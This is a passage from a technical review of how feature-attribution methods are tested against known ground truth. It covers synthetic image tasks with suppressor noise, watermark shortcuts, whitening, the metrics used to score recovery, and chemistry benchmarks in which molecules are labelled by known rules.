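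The methods usually did worse on blurred noise than on independent noise, most clearly in the rigid task. No method was best overall. With blurred backgrounds, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all of them on the rigid and XOR tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task but generalised poorly to most non-linear ones, although they came out best on XOR. Explanations for the two kinds of network could also differ greatly on the same task, even when both networks were accurate.

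It is harder to say how much of the drop is due to suppressors, because the shapes were not equally strong on both backgrounds. The table gives the shape's weight in the mixture and the networks' accuracy.

| Task | Shape weight, independent noise | Shape weight, blurred noise | Fully connected accuracy, independent / blurred | Convolutional accuracy, independent / blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
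| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 87.9% / 100.0% | 90.1% / 99.9% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 | 85.8% / 89.2% | 100.0% / 98.5% |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 0.375 | 88.9% / 99.5% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% |

In the linear task, the networks became more accurate on blurred noise even though the shapes were fainter. That would be expected if the networks were cancelling noise, so they were probably using the suppressors. But the shapes were fainter on the blurred background in three of the four tasks (all except XOR), and a fainter shape may be harder to recover for reasons unrelated to suppressors.

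The edge detector's success raises the same problem as the success of personalized PageRank on planted motifs. An attribution method that does as well as the edge detector may only be tracing outlines.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether conspicuous shapes attract high scores whatever the model has learned. They prepared three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, which made the watermark a shortcut for telling the classes apart. In the balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, and in the third version no photographs had it.

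Convolutional networks trained on the confounded photographs used the shortcut. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on confounded test data but 0.79 on balanced data, while networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then applied deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation to every test photograph, with and without the watermark. (Deconvolution passes a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive part.) Ignoring the signs of the scores, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For all three kinds of training, the ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it.

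The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data accounted for only 2% to 3%. As expected, the watermark received slightly more importance when it was a shortcut, but the difference was too small to help find the shortcut. The watermark scored highest in networks that had never seen one in training.

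A further experiment reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures were the same and retrained networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the networks trained on confounded or balanced data. Deconvolution and the other variant of layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark. The other methods probably reversed because, with a zero baseline, they multiply by the input value or come close to doing so, and the reversed code gives bright pixels small values.

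A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images instead of adding a watermark. Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue to the class in training.

These results are strong evidence that the methods, with their default settings, cannot tell a shortcut from a harmless mark in this type of network. Clark and colleagues also conclude that the importance scores depend mostly on the test image and are largely independent of the model. The watermark results alone do not establish that. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.87 on balanced test data, so the watermark did disturb them, and a faithful method should give it some importance. A network trained on balanced data might also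 use parts of the watermark as a suppressor. The result with the reversed colour code is harder to explain this way, because the reversal changed the importance scores without any comparable change in what the networks could do.

In tests with simulated labels, the planted drivers should not stand out. Clark and colleagues recommend matching them to the brightness and contrast of their surroundings.

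### Removing the correlations first

Suppressors work only because inputs are correlated, so one possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening does this by replacing the inputs with uncorrelated linear combinations of them, each with a variance of 1. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues tried five such transformations in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (February 2026), using a small version of XAI-TRIS with images of 8 by 8 pixels. They trained the same three types of model on the transformed images with blurred noise, required at least 80% accuracy, and compared 16 attribution methods.

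Three transformations worked best, namely sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation. They raised recovery, averaged over methods and tasks, almost to the level for independent noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. Cholesky whitening processes the pixels in a fixed order, and partial regression replaces each input with the part that a linear combination of the others cannot predict. The benefit varied a lot across attribution methods and models.

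The ranking was the opposite with two inputs. Clark and colleagues calculated the best linear model for predicting a label from one informative input and one suppressor, and only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero.

In the running example, the part of x₁ that x₂ cannot predict is x₁ − x₂, which is z. The best model now needs only this new input and can ignore the other one. But the new input contains x₂, so the subtraction now happens during data preparation instead of in the model. The part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict is x₂ − 0.8x₁, or 0.2d − 0.8z, so the second input, which used to be pure noise, now carries information about the label.

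Sphering also mixes the label into the second input, turning it into roughly 0.42d − 0.55z. After either transformation, the old list with x₁ as the only important input no longer fits the training data. The same concern applies to the images, because whitening can spread information about the shape into the background, but Clark and colleagues still graded against the original shape pixels. Better agreement with the shape is useful to someone who wants to locate it, but it does not show that the attribution methods describe a model any better.

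### Interactions and absences

The association property is problematic when the label depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose the noise d is now +1 or −1 with equal probability and multiplies the label instead of being added to it, so that x₁ = z · d and x₂ = d. The label is then the product x₁ · x₂, and neither input alone gives any information about it. Under a strict association rule, both would count as unimportant, even though together they determine the label exactly.

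A different simulation could draw x₁ and x₂ at random and then set the label to their product, which would clearly make both inputs drivers. But this simulation produces exactly the same data as the one in which x₂ is noise, so no statistical test can tell an interacting driver from a suppressor here, and doing so requires knowledge of the mechanism. At (1, 1), cc-Shapley assigns ½ to each input if the label is computed from the inputs, but ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂ if the label is generated first.

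The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has this structure, because each shape is added equally often in both classes. The shapes' pixels count as important only because the benchmark also accepts inputs that are associated with the label "by construction". Martin and Haufe agree that looking at inputs one at a time misses interactions, which is why they want a causal version of the Shapley value and not just separate tests.

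A label can also depend on something that is missing. In the linear task of XAI-TRIS, an empty top left corner identifies the class as reliably as an L at the bottom right, so the list of important pixels includes the positions of both shapes in every image. Many methods can't easily assign importance to a missing feature. For example, suppose a model is f = 1 − x, where x is 1 if a mark is present and 0 if not. When the mark is missing, the output is 1, but input times gradient gives 0 · (−1) = 0, and so does integrated gradients with a zero baseline. With a baseline of 1, integrated gradients gives (0 − 1) · (−1) = 1, so the choice of baseline determines whether this method counts the missing mark as important.

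In the confounded data from the watermark experiment, for example, a missing watermark was as good a sign of a cat as a watermark was of a dog, and it was always missing from the same place. Yet in photographs without the watermark, the methods gave that area only about average importance. The scores cannot show whether the networks relied mainly on the watermark's presence or the methods missed their use of its absence.

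## How recovery of the known inputs is scored

Researchers score an attribution by comparing it with the inputs known to be drivers. They use several metrics for this, and the same attribution can get an excellent score on one and a mediocre score on another.

In a molecule with ten atoms, three of which are drivers, an attribution method might give the drivers scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, one other atom 0.5, and the remaining six 0.1 each. These scores would mean that the method clearly found two drivers, nearly missed the third and wrongly highlighted one other atom.

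### Four common scores

**AUROC**, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen driver has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-driver atom, with ties counting as half. Here, 3 drivers and 7 other atoms make 21 pairs. The driver has the higher score in every pair except one, where the driver has 0.2 and the other atom has 0.5, so the AUROC is 20/21 ≈ 0.95. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) calculate the AUROC for each molecule and report the average.

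**Precision among the top k** is the fraction of the k highest-scoring atoms that are drivers, where k is usually the number of drivers. The top three atoms score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and two of them are drivers, so the precision is 2/3, or about 0.67.

**Cosine similarity** treats the scores aᵢ and the reference rᵢ (1 for a driver, 0 otherwise) as two vectors and measures how closely their directions agree:

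Σ aᵢrᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ rᵢ²) = 2.0 / (√1.99 · √3) = 0.82

**The share of attribution on drivers** is the sum of the drivers' scores divided by the sum of all scores, here 2.0/3.1 = 0.65. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced this measure as "relevance mass accuracy" and top-k precision as "relevance rank accuracy". It used both to test heatmaps for a network that answers questions about pictures of simple 3D objects.

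### What each score hides

Small changes to the example show what each score fails to register.

| Attribution | AUROC | Precision, top 3 | Cosine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Same order, but drivers at 0.51, 0.50 and 0.48, one other atom at 0.49 and six at 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Weakest driver lowered from 0.2 to 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
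| Six lowest scores lowered from 0.1 to 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| One driver at 1, everything else at 0 | 0.67 | 0.48 (ties broken at random) | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Ninety more atoms added, each at 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.95 even when the attribution is almost flat. When drivers are rare, it can also be high even though the top-ranked atoms are wrong. If three drivers rank fourth, fifth and sixth among 100 atoms, the AUROC is 0.97, but a chemist who looked at the top three atoms would find no drivers.

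Attributions can have a high AUROC even when many of the top-ranked inputs are not drivers. Matveieva and Polishchuk (2021), in *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models*, study models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure. In one of their simulated tasks, a molecule is active if it has a hydrogen-bond donor and a hydrogen-bond acceptor 9 to 10 ångströms apart, so each active molecule has two drivers. For the models with the best attributions, the attributions had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.89, but only 30% to 57% of the two top-ranked atoms were drivers.

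Average precision, a common alternative, is the mean of the precision values at each driver's rank. In the original example, it is (1 + 1 + ¾)/3 = 0.92, and adding ninety low-scoring atoms doesn't change it. When the three drivers rank fourth to sixth, it is 0.38. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), which compares attributions with words that people marked as relevant, reports average precision because AUROC can look too optimistic when few words are marked.

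Top-k precision does not depend on the ranking below the cut-off. With a cut-off of three, it gives the same score whether the third driver is ranked fourth or last, but that difference in rank matters a lot to someone willing to check five atoms.

Cosine similarity squares the attribution scores in its denominator, so small false attributions hardly affect it. Removing all six scores of 0.1 raises the cosine by only 0.01 but raises the share from 0.65 to 0.80. The cosine can also include information that other measures leave out. For DNA, a gradient has four values at each position, one for each possible letter. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) uses all four values for the cosine but only the value of the letter present for AUROC. The two measures can therefore differ because they use different parts of the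 attribution.

An attribution that puts everything on one driver gets a perfect share of 1.00, even though it misses the other two. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) include the share in *EXACT*, a platform for testing attribution methods, so that an explanation does not lose marks for leaving out drivers that the model ignores. Ignoring omissions is sensible if the aim is to test faithfulness without knowing which drivers the model uses, but it is a defect if the model is known to use all three.

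Some scores also compare amounts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, whose reference scores are graded, use a similarity measure that adds up the smaller of the attribution and reference values for each input, Σ min(aᵢ, gᵢ). If both sets of values sum to 1 and the reference gives each of the three drivers a third, an attribution that puts everything on one driver scores only 0.33. They also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ gᵢ log(gᵢ/aᵢ), where lower is better. It severely penalizes near-zero scores for important inputs.

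For images, EXACT also measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the reference. Unlike the four common scores, this gives partial credit for attribution that falls close to the reference. But the distance is divided by the image's diagonal, so poor maps can still get fairly high scores. If the reference is a small spot in the centre of a square image, a map that spreads attribution evenly scores about 0.73 out of 1.

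### Drivers that lower the output

The example so far has only positive scores, but a driver can also lower the output. In another task from Matveieva and Polishchuk, the label is the number of nitrogen atoms minus the number of oxygen atoms. The correct score is 1 for each nitrogen, −1 for each oxygen and 0 for everything else.

Suppose a molecule has one nitrogen, one oxygen and eight carbons, and the correct scores are 1 for the nitrogen, −1 for the oxygen and 0 for each carbon. An attribution method gets every score right. If both the nitrogen and the oxygen count as drivers that should rank high, the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for guessing, because the oxygen's correct score puts it last. The share can't be calculated, because the scores add up to zero.

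Taking absolute values raises the AUROC to 1. But a method that got both signs wrong would also score 1, and a chemist who followed it to increase the property would wrongly remove the nitrogen and keep the oxygen. Matveieva and Polishchuk avoid this by calculating one AUROC for atoms that raise the output and another for atoms that lower it. The correct attribution gets 1 on both and the reversed one gets 0 on both. McCloskey and colleagues do something similar for rules that require a chemical group to be absent. They multiply the scores by −1 before ranking the atoms of that group, then average the result with the AUROC for the groups that must be present.

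Arras and colleagues dropped the sign because they wanted to know where the attribution fell. They merged each pixel's three colour values into one positive number in ten ways, and reported the best of the ten for each method and score. They also tuned the methods' settings on the benchmark. Their results are therefore closer to the best each method can do than to what a user without a reference should expect.

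### Molecules without a driver

If the task is to detect boron, a molecule without boron has no atoms to find, and none of the four scores works. AUROC has no pairs to compare, top-k precision and the cosine require dividing by zero, and the share is zero whatever the method does. Matveieva and Polishchuk leave such molecules out of their average AUROC, so a method is not penalized for highlighting atoms in them.

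Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, score these cases separately. Their benchmark has 50,000 real molecules labelled by rules, and in the boron task about 98% of the molecules have no driver. They argue that the right attribution for such a molecule is even, with no atom standing out, and they test for this with the interquartile range:

1. Find the first quartile Q1 and the third quartile Q3 of the molecule's scores, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of them lie.
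2. Calculate the interquartile range, IQR = Q3 − Q1.
3. Count a score as an outlier if it is below Q1 − 1.5 · IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 · IQR.
4. Give the attribution 1 if there are no outliers and 0 if there are any.

Suppose the ten scores from the first example belonged to a molecule with no drivers. With the usual interpolation, Q1 is 0.1, Q3 is 0.425 and the upper limit is 0.9125. The atom with a score of 1.0 is an outlier, so the attribution fails. Another common way of finding quartiles puts Q3 at 0.5 and the upper limit at 1.1, so the attribution passes. The choice of quartile method matters less for larger molecules, and those in B-XAIC average about 35 atoms.

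The test works without a fixed threshold. Proszewska and colleagues found that one method gave every atom a score near zero while another gave every atom about 4.5, and the test counts both as even. But the test can be too strict or too lenient. If nine atoms score 0.100 and one scores 0.101, the interquartile range is zero and the tenth atom is an outlier. If the scores rise from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, there are no outliers, although the highest is ten times the lowest.

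An even attribution may also misrepresent the model. For example, if a network uses nitrogen as weak evidence against boron, a faithful attribution would give nitrogen a different score from carbon. The outlier test therefore measures plausibility.

### Random scores and trivial rules

How good a share of 0.65 is depends on what fraction of the atoms are drivers. In B-XAIC's boron task, drivers make up about 4% of the atoms in molecules that have any, so 0.65 would be about sixteen times the share from an even attribution. In the task of deciding whether a molecule has more than four rings, drivers make up 64% of the atoms, so 0.65 is no better than an even attribution.

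The same goes for the other scores. In the ten-atom example, random scores between 0 and 1 give an average AUROC of 0.5, a precision of 0.3, a share of 0.3 and a cosine of about 0.48. With the ninety extra atoms, the random share falls to 0.03. The attribution's share also falls, from 0.65 to 0.17, but it rises from about twice the random share to more than five times it. Baer's software can adjust AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve for the proportion of drivers.

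Random scores also help check the scoring procedure. When a molecule has more than one correct answer, for instance because either of two groups is enough for a positive label, McCloskey and colleagues calculate the AUROC for each answer and keep the highest. Keeping the highest also raises the average score of a method that guesses. If either of two atoms in a ten-atom molecule is a valid answer, random scores average an AUROC of about 0.70 instead of 0.5.

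Combining scores can also raise the baseline. A method that gave every atom the same score would always pass the B-XAIC outlier test and get an AUROC of 0.5 on molecules with drivers, for an average of 0.75. Proszewska and colleagues report a best average for atoms of 0.67 on their most accurate type of network. Their table doesn't include this baseline, so a reader could easily take 0.67 for a moderate success. The two results are better read separately, because one method may be good at finding drivers and another at not singling out atoms in molecules without them.

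Random scores can do well when there are few inputs to choose from. *Perturb More, Trap More* (2020) reports that random scores were reasonably accurate for this reason on two benchmarks with motifs attached to trees.

Beating random scores is still easy, because a rule that ignores the model can do it too. Personalized PageRank did so on planted motifs, and edge detectors did so on images. Arras and colleagues note that pointing at the centre of a photograph does well on the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest score falls on the right object. In the boron task, a rule that gave rarer elements higher scores would nearly always rank boron first.

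*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies this kind of check to a different problem, finding the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. On one set of 126 attempts, always blaming the first step was right 15.9% of the time. Six of ten published results were clearly better than the best rule that ignored what the agent had done. The baseline needs a margin of error as well as the method, because eight results would have seemed clearly better if the analysis had treated the rule's accuracy as exactly known rather than estimated from a limited number of attempts.

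### True and inverted references

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) check the scoring itself with three artificial attributions. If the reference gives a graph edge the weight w, Truth gives it w, Inverse gives it 1 − w, and Random gives it a random number between 0 and 1. With a binary reference, Truth must get an AUROC of 1 and Inverse 0, so the comparison is more useful for scores that do not use the reference, such as those based on deleting edges. If the network relies on the reference edges, a sound score should rank Truth first and Inverse last.

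The usual faithfulness score, which tests whether the highlighted edges alone reproduce the network's output, can fail this check badly. On one dataset of graphs made from handwritten digits, Inverse came first.

Amara and colleagues looked for the cause using graphs that contained either a house or a grid. They deleted the highest-scoring edges and measured the network's accuracy on what remained. Accuracy fell for all three attributions, even for Inverse, which scores the irrelevant edges highest. The likely reason is that the damaged graphs were unlike anything in the training data. Without the Inverse result, a fall in accuracy would have looked like evidence that a method had found the important edges.

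Their remedy is to train the network further on the reduced graphs before testing it. The GInX score is 1 minus the accuracy after deleting the top fraction t of the edges, so a higher score means the deleted edges carried more information. On the house and grid graphs, the score ranked the three attributions correctly. Accuracy fell sharply for Truth once 10% of the edges were deleted and began to fall for Random after 20%, but did not fall for Inverse.

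On all but one of the datasets with a reference, Random did about as much damage as Truth. Amara and colleagues suggest that random deletion removes a few important edges, which is enough to do this damage because the edges are correlated. They also found that several popular methods, including integrated gradients, removed edges that were less informative than those Random removed, and concluded that these methods are no better than random. That is a reason for caution about the methods, but where Random roughly matches a perfect attribution, the score leaves little room for any method to beat Random.

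Further training also means that the network being tested is no longer the one that the attribution explained. In the earlier example of a model that uses only x₂, an exact copy of x₁, a faithful attribution ranks x₂ first. Deleting x₂ and retraining would not reduce accuracy, because the new model could use x₁ instead, and the GInX score would wrongly indicate that x₂ had not mattered to the original model.

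## Molecules and antibodies labelled by a known rule

Researchers can also take real molecules and simulate only the labels. Software can check whether a molecule contains a given group of atoms, so it can apply a rule such as "active if it contains an ether and no alcohol" to a whole chemical database, labelling every molecule without error and identifying the atoms responsible. But chemists made these molecules for particular purposes, so they are not a random sample. Groups of atoms that are irrelevant to the rule often occur together with groups that are relevant, and a network may learn either.

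### Sixteen binding rules

In 2018, McCloskey and colleagues used such labels to test whether networks that predict drug binding learn the reason for it. They wrote 16 rules from ten functional groups (small arrangements of atoms that recur in many molecules). Each rule combined up to four groups using "and", "or" and "not". Under one rule, a molecule counted as binding if it contained a primary amine (a nitrogen with two hydrogens), an ether (an oxygen between two carbons) and a phenyl group (a ring of six carbons).

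The molecules came from ZINC, a public database of compounds for sale. The team drew 1,200 molecules for every combination of groups present and absent, so that the presence of one group in a rule would not predict the presence of another. A rule with three groups has eight combinations and therefore 9,600 molecules. The team kept about a tenth of these for testing.

For each rule they trained two graph neural networks, a graph convolution network and a message passing network, and scored the atoms with integrated gradients. Their baseline was a molecule with every feature set to zero. Without training on this baseline, the networks could give any output for it, so they included it in the training data. Each batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the baseline labelled as binding, and 33 copies labelled as not binding. This brought the output for the baseline to 0.5,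 midway between the two labels.

On the test molecules, the graph convolution networks had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every rule. The message passing networks did as well except on two of the longest rules, where their AUROCs were 0.94 and 0.98. Recovery, which is also an AUROC here but compares atoms within a molecule, was often much lower.

| Rule | Recovery, graph convolution | Recovery, message passing |
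|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene (two fused rings) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No primary amine | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fluoride, alcohol and no alkene | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride, unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Recovery tended to fall as the rules got longer, but it was better for the three-group rule about fluoride, alcohol and alkene than for several rules with two groups.

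### Molecules that fooled the networks

To find out whether the networks or integrated gradients were at fault, McCloskey and colleagues looked for molecules that a network classified correctly but whose scores fell on the wrong atoms. They then altered each molecule near those atoms without changing its correct label.

One molecule contained the amine, ether and phenyl that its rule required, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. Some of the attribution score fell on other ring atoms. The team changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the probability dropped to 0.20. In another molecule, the score fell on the carbon of a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen), which was not part of the rule. Changing the double bond to a single bond lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.018, although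 the correct label was still "binding". The team found at least one such molecule for every rule without high recovery.

The balancing did not prevent this because it covered only the groups named in the rule, not their surroundings. For example, if most amines in the database are attached to the rest of the molecule in a similar way, a network can learn the attachment along with the amine. The test molecules come from the same database, so they don't reveal the mistake.

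The experiment proves that these networks did not compute the rule, because their predictions changed on altered molecules whose labels stayed the same. This would hold even if someone had found those molecules by luck, without any attribution method.

The evidence about integrated gradients is weaker. McCloskey and colleagues assumed the method was faithful, then treated the successful alterations as confirmation. Changes near wrongly highlighted atoms did make the predictions wrong, which counts in the method's favour. But they don't report how many alterations failed, or whether changes near low-scoring atoms would have worked as well. If a network relies on many shortcuts, changes almost anywhere in the molecule may fool it. So the low recovery is no reason to distrust integrated gradients, but the experiment does not establish that its score for each atom was right.

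They also proposed using the test on real datasets. A chemist writes down a hypothesis about which atoms cause binding, relabels the dataset accordingly and trains a network on the new labels. If the attribution method recovers those atoms poorly even though the labels contain no errors, it probably also does poorly on a network trained on the real labels.

They tried this on molecules from a dataset for the protein ADRB2. Their hypothesis was that a molecule binds if it has a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to a charged nitrogen, which gave 934 positive and 14,290 negative molecules. The network's AUROC on test molecules was 1.0, but recovery was 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores. Only the charged nitrogen consistently got high scores. The network still gave a 0.995 probability of binding to a molecule that the team had altered so that it no longer fitted the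 hypothesis. This looks like the problem with the house motif, where a triangle alone may be enough to identify the house.

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to more attribution methods and four types of network. Integrated gradients and class activation mapping, which multiplies each atom's values in the last layer by the network's output weights, recovered the drivers best. The researchers also planted a shortcut by training networks to detect one group, P, while a second group, Q, accompanied it more and more often. The networks got worse at recognising P alone and better at recognising it with Q, and the scores from the same two methods increasingly covered both groups. This is better evidence of faithfulness than high recovery on a fixed dataset, because the researchers controlled the direction in which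 the networks' reasoning changed.

### A protein made of points

Rules about functional groups leave out the protein, although real binding depends on where a molecule's atoms lie relative to it. Hadfield, Scantlebury and Deane (2023), in *Exploring the ability of machine learning-based virtual screening models*, added a protein in simplified form. They surrounded each ligand, the small molecule that may or may not bind, with a cloud of random points:

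1. Draw a box that extends 5 ångströms beyond the ligand on every side, and scatter points in it.
2. Make each point a hydrogen-bond donor or a hydrogen-bond acceptor at random.
3. Delete points within 2 ångströms of the ligand, and thin out the rest so that no two are within 3 ångströms of each other.
4. Label the ligand active if one of its donors is within 4 ångströms of an acceptor point, or one of its acceptors is within 4 ångströms of a donor point.

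The team gave fewer points to ligands with many donors and acceptors, which would otherwise have been active more often. To check that this worked, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the ligands without the points. With 10,000 ligands from ZINC, it classified 52% of the test set correctly, about the same as guessing. This check is broader than balancing a few named groups, because it would catch any shortcut in the ligand that a random forest can find.

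A second rule adds up contributions from all matching pairs. It includes hydrophobic (water-avoiding) points as well as donors and acceptors. A pair at distance d contributes

10 · d³e⁻ᵈ / 6 for a hydrogen bond, and 3 · d³e⁻ᵈ / 6 for a hydrophobic contact,

and the ligand is active if the total exceeds 4. Both formulas peak at 3 ångströms, where a hydrogen bond contributes 2.24 and a hydrophobic contact 0.67. One hydrogen bond is therefore never enough, but two well-placed ones are. The rule also gives every atom an exact contribution, which serves as its reference score.

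Hadfield and colleagues used only one attribution method, atom masking, which deletes one atom at a time and records how far the model's output falls. Their experiment therefore compares models rather than attribution methods. The random forests received a list of ligand atoms and protein points that were within a fixed distance of each other, while a graph neural network called PointVS received the coordinates. They measured recovery on 500 other ligands, all active.

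With the simple rule, the random forest whose cutoff matched the rule's 4 ångströms was 95% accurate, with a recovery of 0.89. The one with a cutoff of 2.5 ångströms was 62% accurate, with a recovery of 0.57. PointVS, which had to learn the distance from the data, was 89% accurate, with a recovery of 0.85. When a ligand has two contacts, masking can give both atoms a score of zero, as it can with graphs that contain two sufficient motifs.

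The second rule was much harder. The correlation between masking scores and true contributions was at most 0.09 for the random forests and only 0.18 for PointVS. PointVS was better at finding the most important atoms. The average rank it gave the tenth of atoms with the largest contributions was 2.86 times that of a perfect ranking, compared with 4.66 times for the best random forest and 7.38 times for random scores.

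### Training on biased ligands

In real screening data, the ligands that bind often differ from those that don't in ways that have nothing to do with the protein. Hadfield and colleagues added this bias to their simulation by using ligands for five target proteins from each of two public collections, DUD-E and LIT-PCBA. For each ligand, they drew up to 100 synthetic proteins, stopping when the simple rule gave the same label as the real dataset. A model could then predict the label from the geometry, from the ligand alone or from both. A random forest given only the ligand was at least 97% accurate on DUD-E ligands with equal numbers of active and inactive examples.

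They then measured recovery on the same 500 test ligands as before. The table gives the results for four of the ten biased datasets.

| Training ligands | Random forest, 4 Å cutoff | Random forest, 5 Å cutoff | PointVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC (no ligand bias found) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| DUD-E, target FA10 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| DUD-E, target VGFR2 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LIT-PCBA, target MAPK1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
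| LIT-PCBA, target ALDH1 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

Recovery by the random forests fell on all ten datasets. It fell least with the 4 ångström cutoff, perhaps because that cutoff makes the true rule so easy to learn that the shortcut adds little. Recovery by PointVS fell on all five DUD-E datasets but rose on three of the five LIT-PCBA datasets.

The attribution method and the test ligands were the same throughout, so the differences within a column most likely come from what each model learned. This separates the effect of the model from that of the method more cleanly than the altered molecules did. Ligand bias may not have caused the whole drop, because the datasets also differed in class balance. About half of the ZINC examples were active, while in nine of the ten biased datasets more than 90% of the examples belonged to one class. The exception was ALDH1, where PointVS did best.

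### Seven tasks on 50,000 molecules

B-XAIC, the 2025 benchmark by Proszewska and colleagues, compares many attribution methods on the same networks. Its molecules come from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. Each of its seven tasks is a yes-or-no question:

- Does the molecule contain boron?
- Does it contain phosphorus?
- Does it contain any halogen, such as chlorine?
- Does it contain an indole, a particular pair of fused rings?
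- Does it contain one of the patterns known as PAINS, which tend to cause false positives in drug screening?
- Does it have more than four rings?
- Does it have a ring of more than six atoms?

The main results are for the graph isomorphism network, the most accurate of the architectures they tried. The first column shows recovery, averaged over the tasks. The second shows the share of molecules without a driver in which the outlier test found no atom that stood out.

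| Attribution method | Recovery of atoms | No outliers when there is no driver |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Input times gradient | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Deconvolution | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| GraphMask | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The methods that found the drivers also tended to highlight atoms in molecules that had no drivers. The methods that avoided this were close to chance at finding drivers. When the team scored bonds instead of atoms, the best recovery was only 0.65. All the methods identified single atoms more easily than rings.

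Proszewska and colleagues conclude that popular attribution methods struggle with simple patterns even when the network is nearly perfect. They write that the network's F1 score exceeded 98% on every task, but their table gives 92.9% for PAINS and 93.0% for large rings. Only 5.5% of the molecules have a large ring, so a model that always predicted "no" would score about 92% if F1 were averaged over both classes in proportion to their size. If the table uses that average, the network had barely learned to detect large rings, and no faithful method could be expected to highlight them.

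They acknowledge that the network, rather than the attribution method, may cause poor recovery, and report that more accurate networks tended to have better recovery, especially on PAINS. The single-atom tasks are the fairest tests of the methods, because the network's F1 score on them was above 99.9%, and it could hardly be that accurate without detecting the atom. The methods also did best on those tasks, so the averages probably make them look worse than they are.

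Sułek, Klimczak and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty with a harder rule in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bioactivity Prediction*. They took 2,131 molecules that chemists had tested against CDK2, a protein involved in resistance to some breast cancer drugs. They labelled each molecule by whether it could match a pharmacophore, here a spatial pattern of five features, including two aromatic rings and a hydrogen-bond donor. Four types of model reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90 on ordinary test molecules. The team then made small changes to molecules that broke the pattern, much as McCloskey and colleagues had done, and the AUROCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.73. When they changed the distance between the rings, the models were wrong about half the time.

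Recovery was between 0.41 and 0.54. Marking every aromatic atom, without looking at the model, gave 0.75. Sułek and colleagues infer that typical explanation methods do not suit this kind of task. But their altered molecules show that the models had not learned the pattern, so even a perfectly faithful method could have scored this badly.

### From functional groups to mutagenicity

*Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction* (Khasanova and Tetko, Helmholtz Munich, 2026) starts with a task that a network can solve perfectly (AUROC 1.0). The network reads a molecule as a SMILES string, a standard way of writing its structure as text, and predicts which functional groups are present. Khasanova and Tetko applied five attribution methods: integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, occlusion (which blanks out one character at a time) and Grad-CAM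 (which scores regions from the activity of the convolutional layers).

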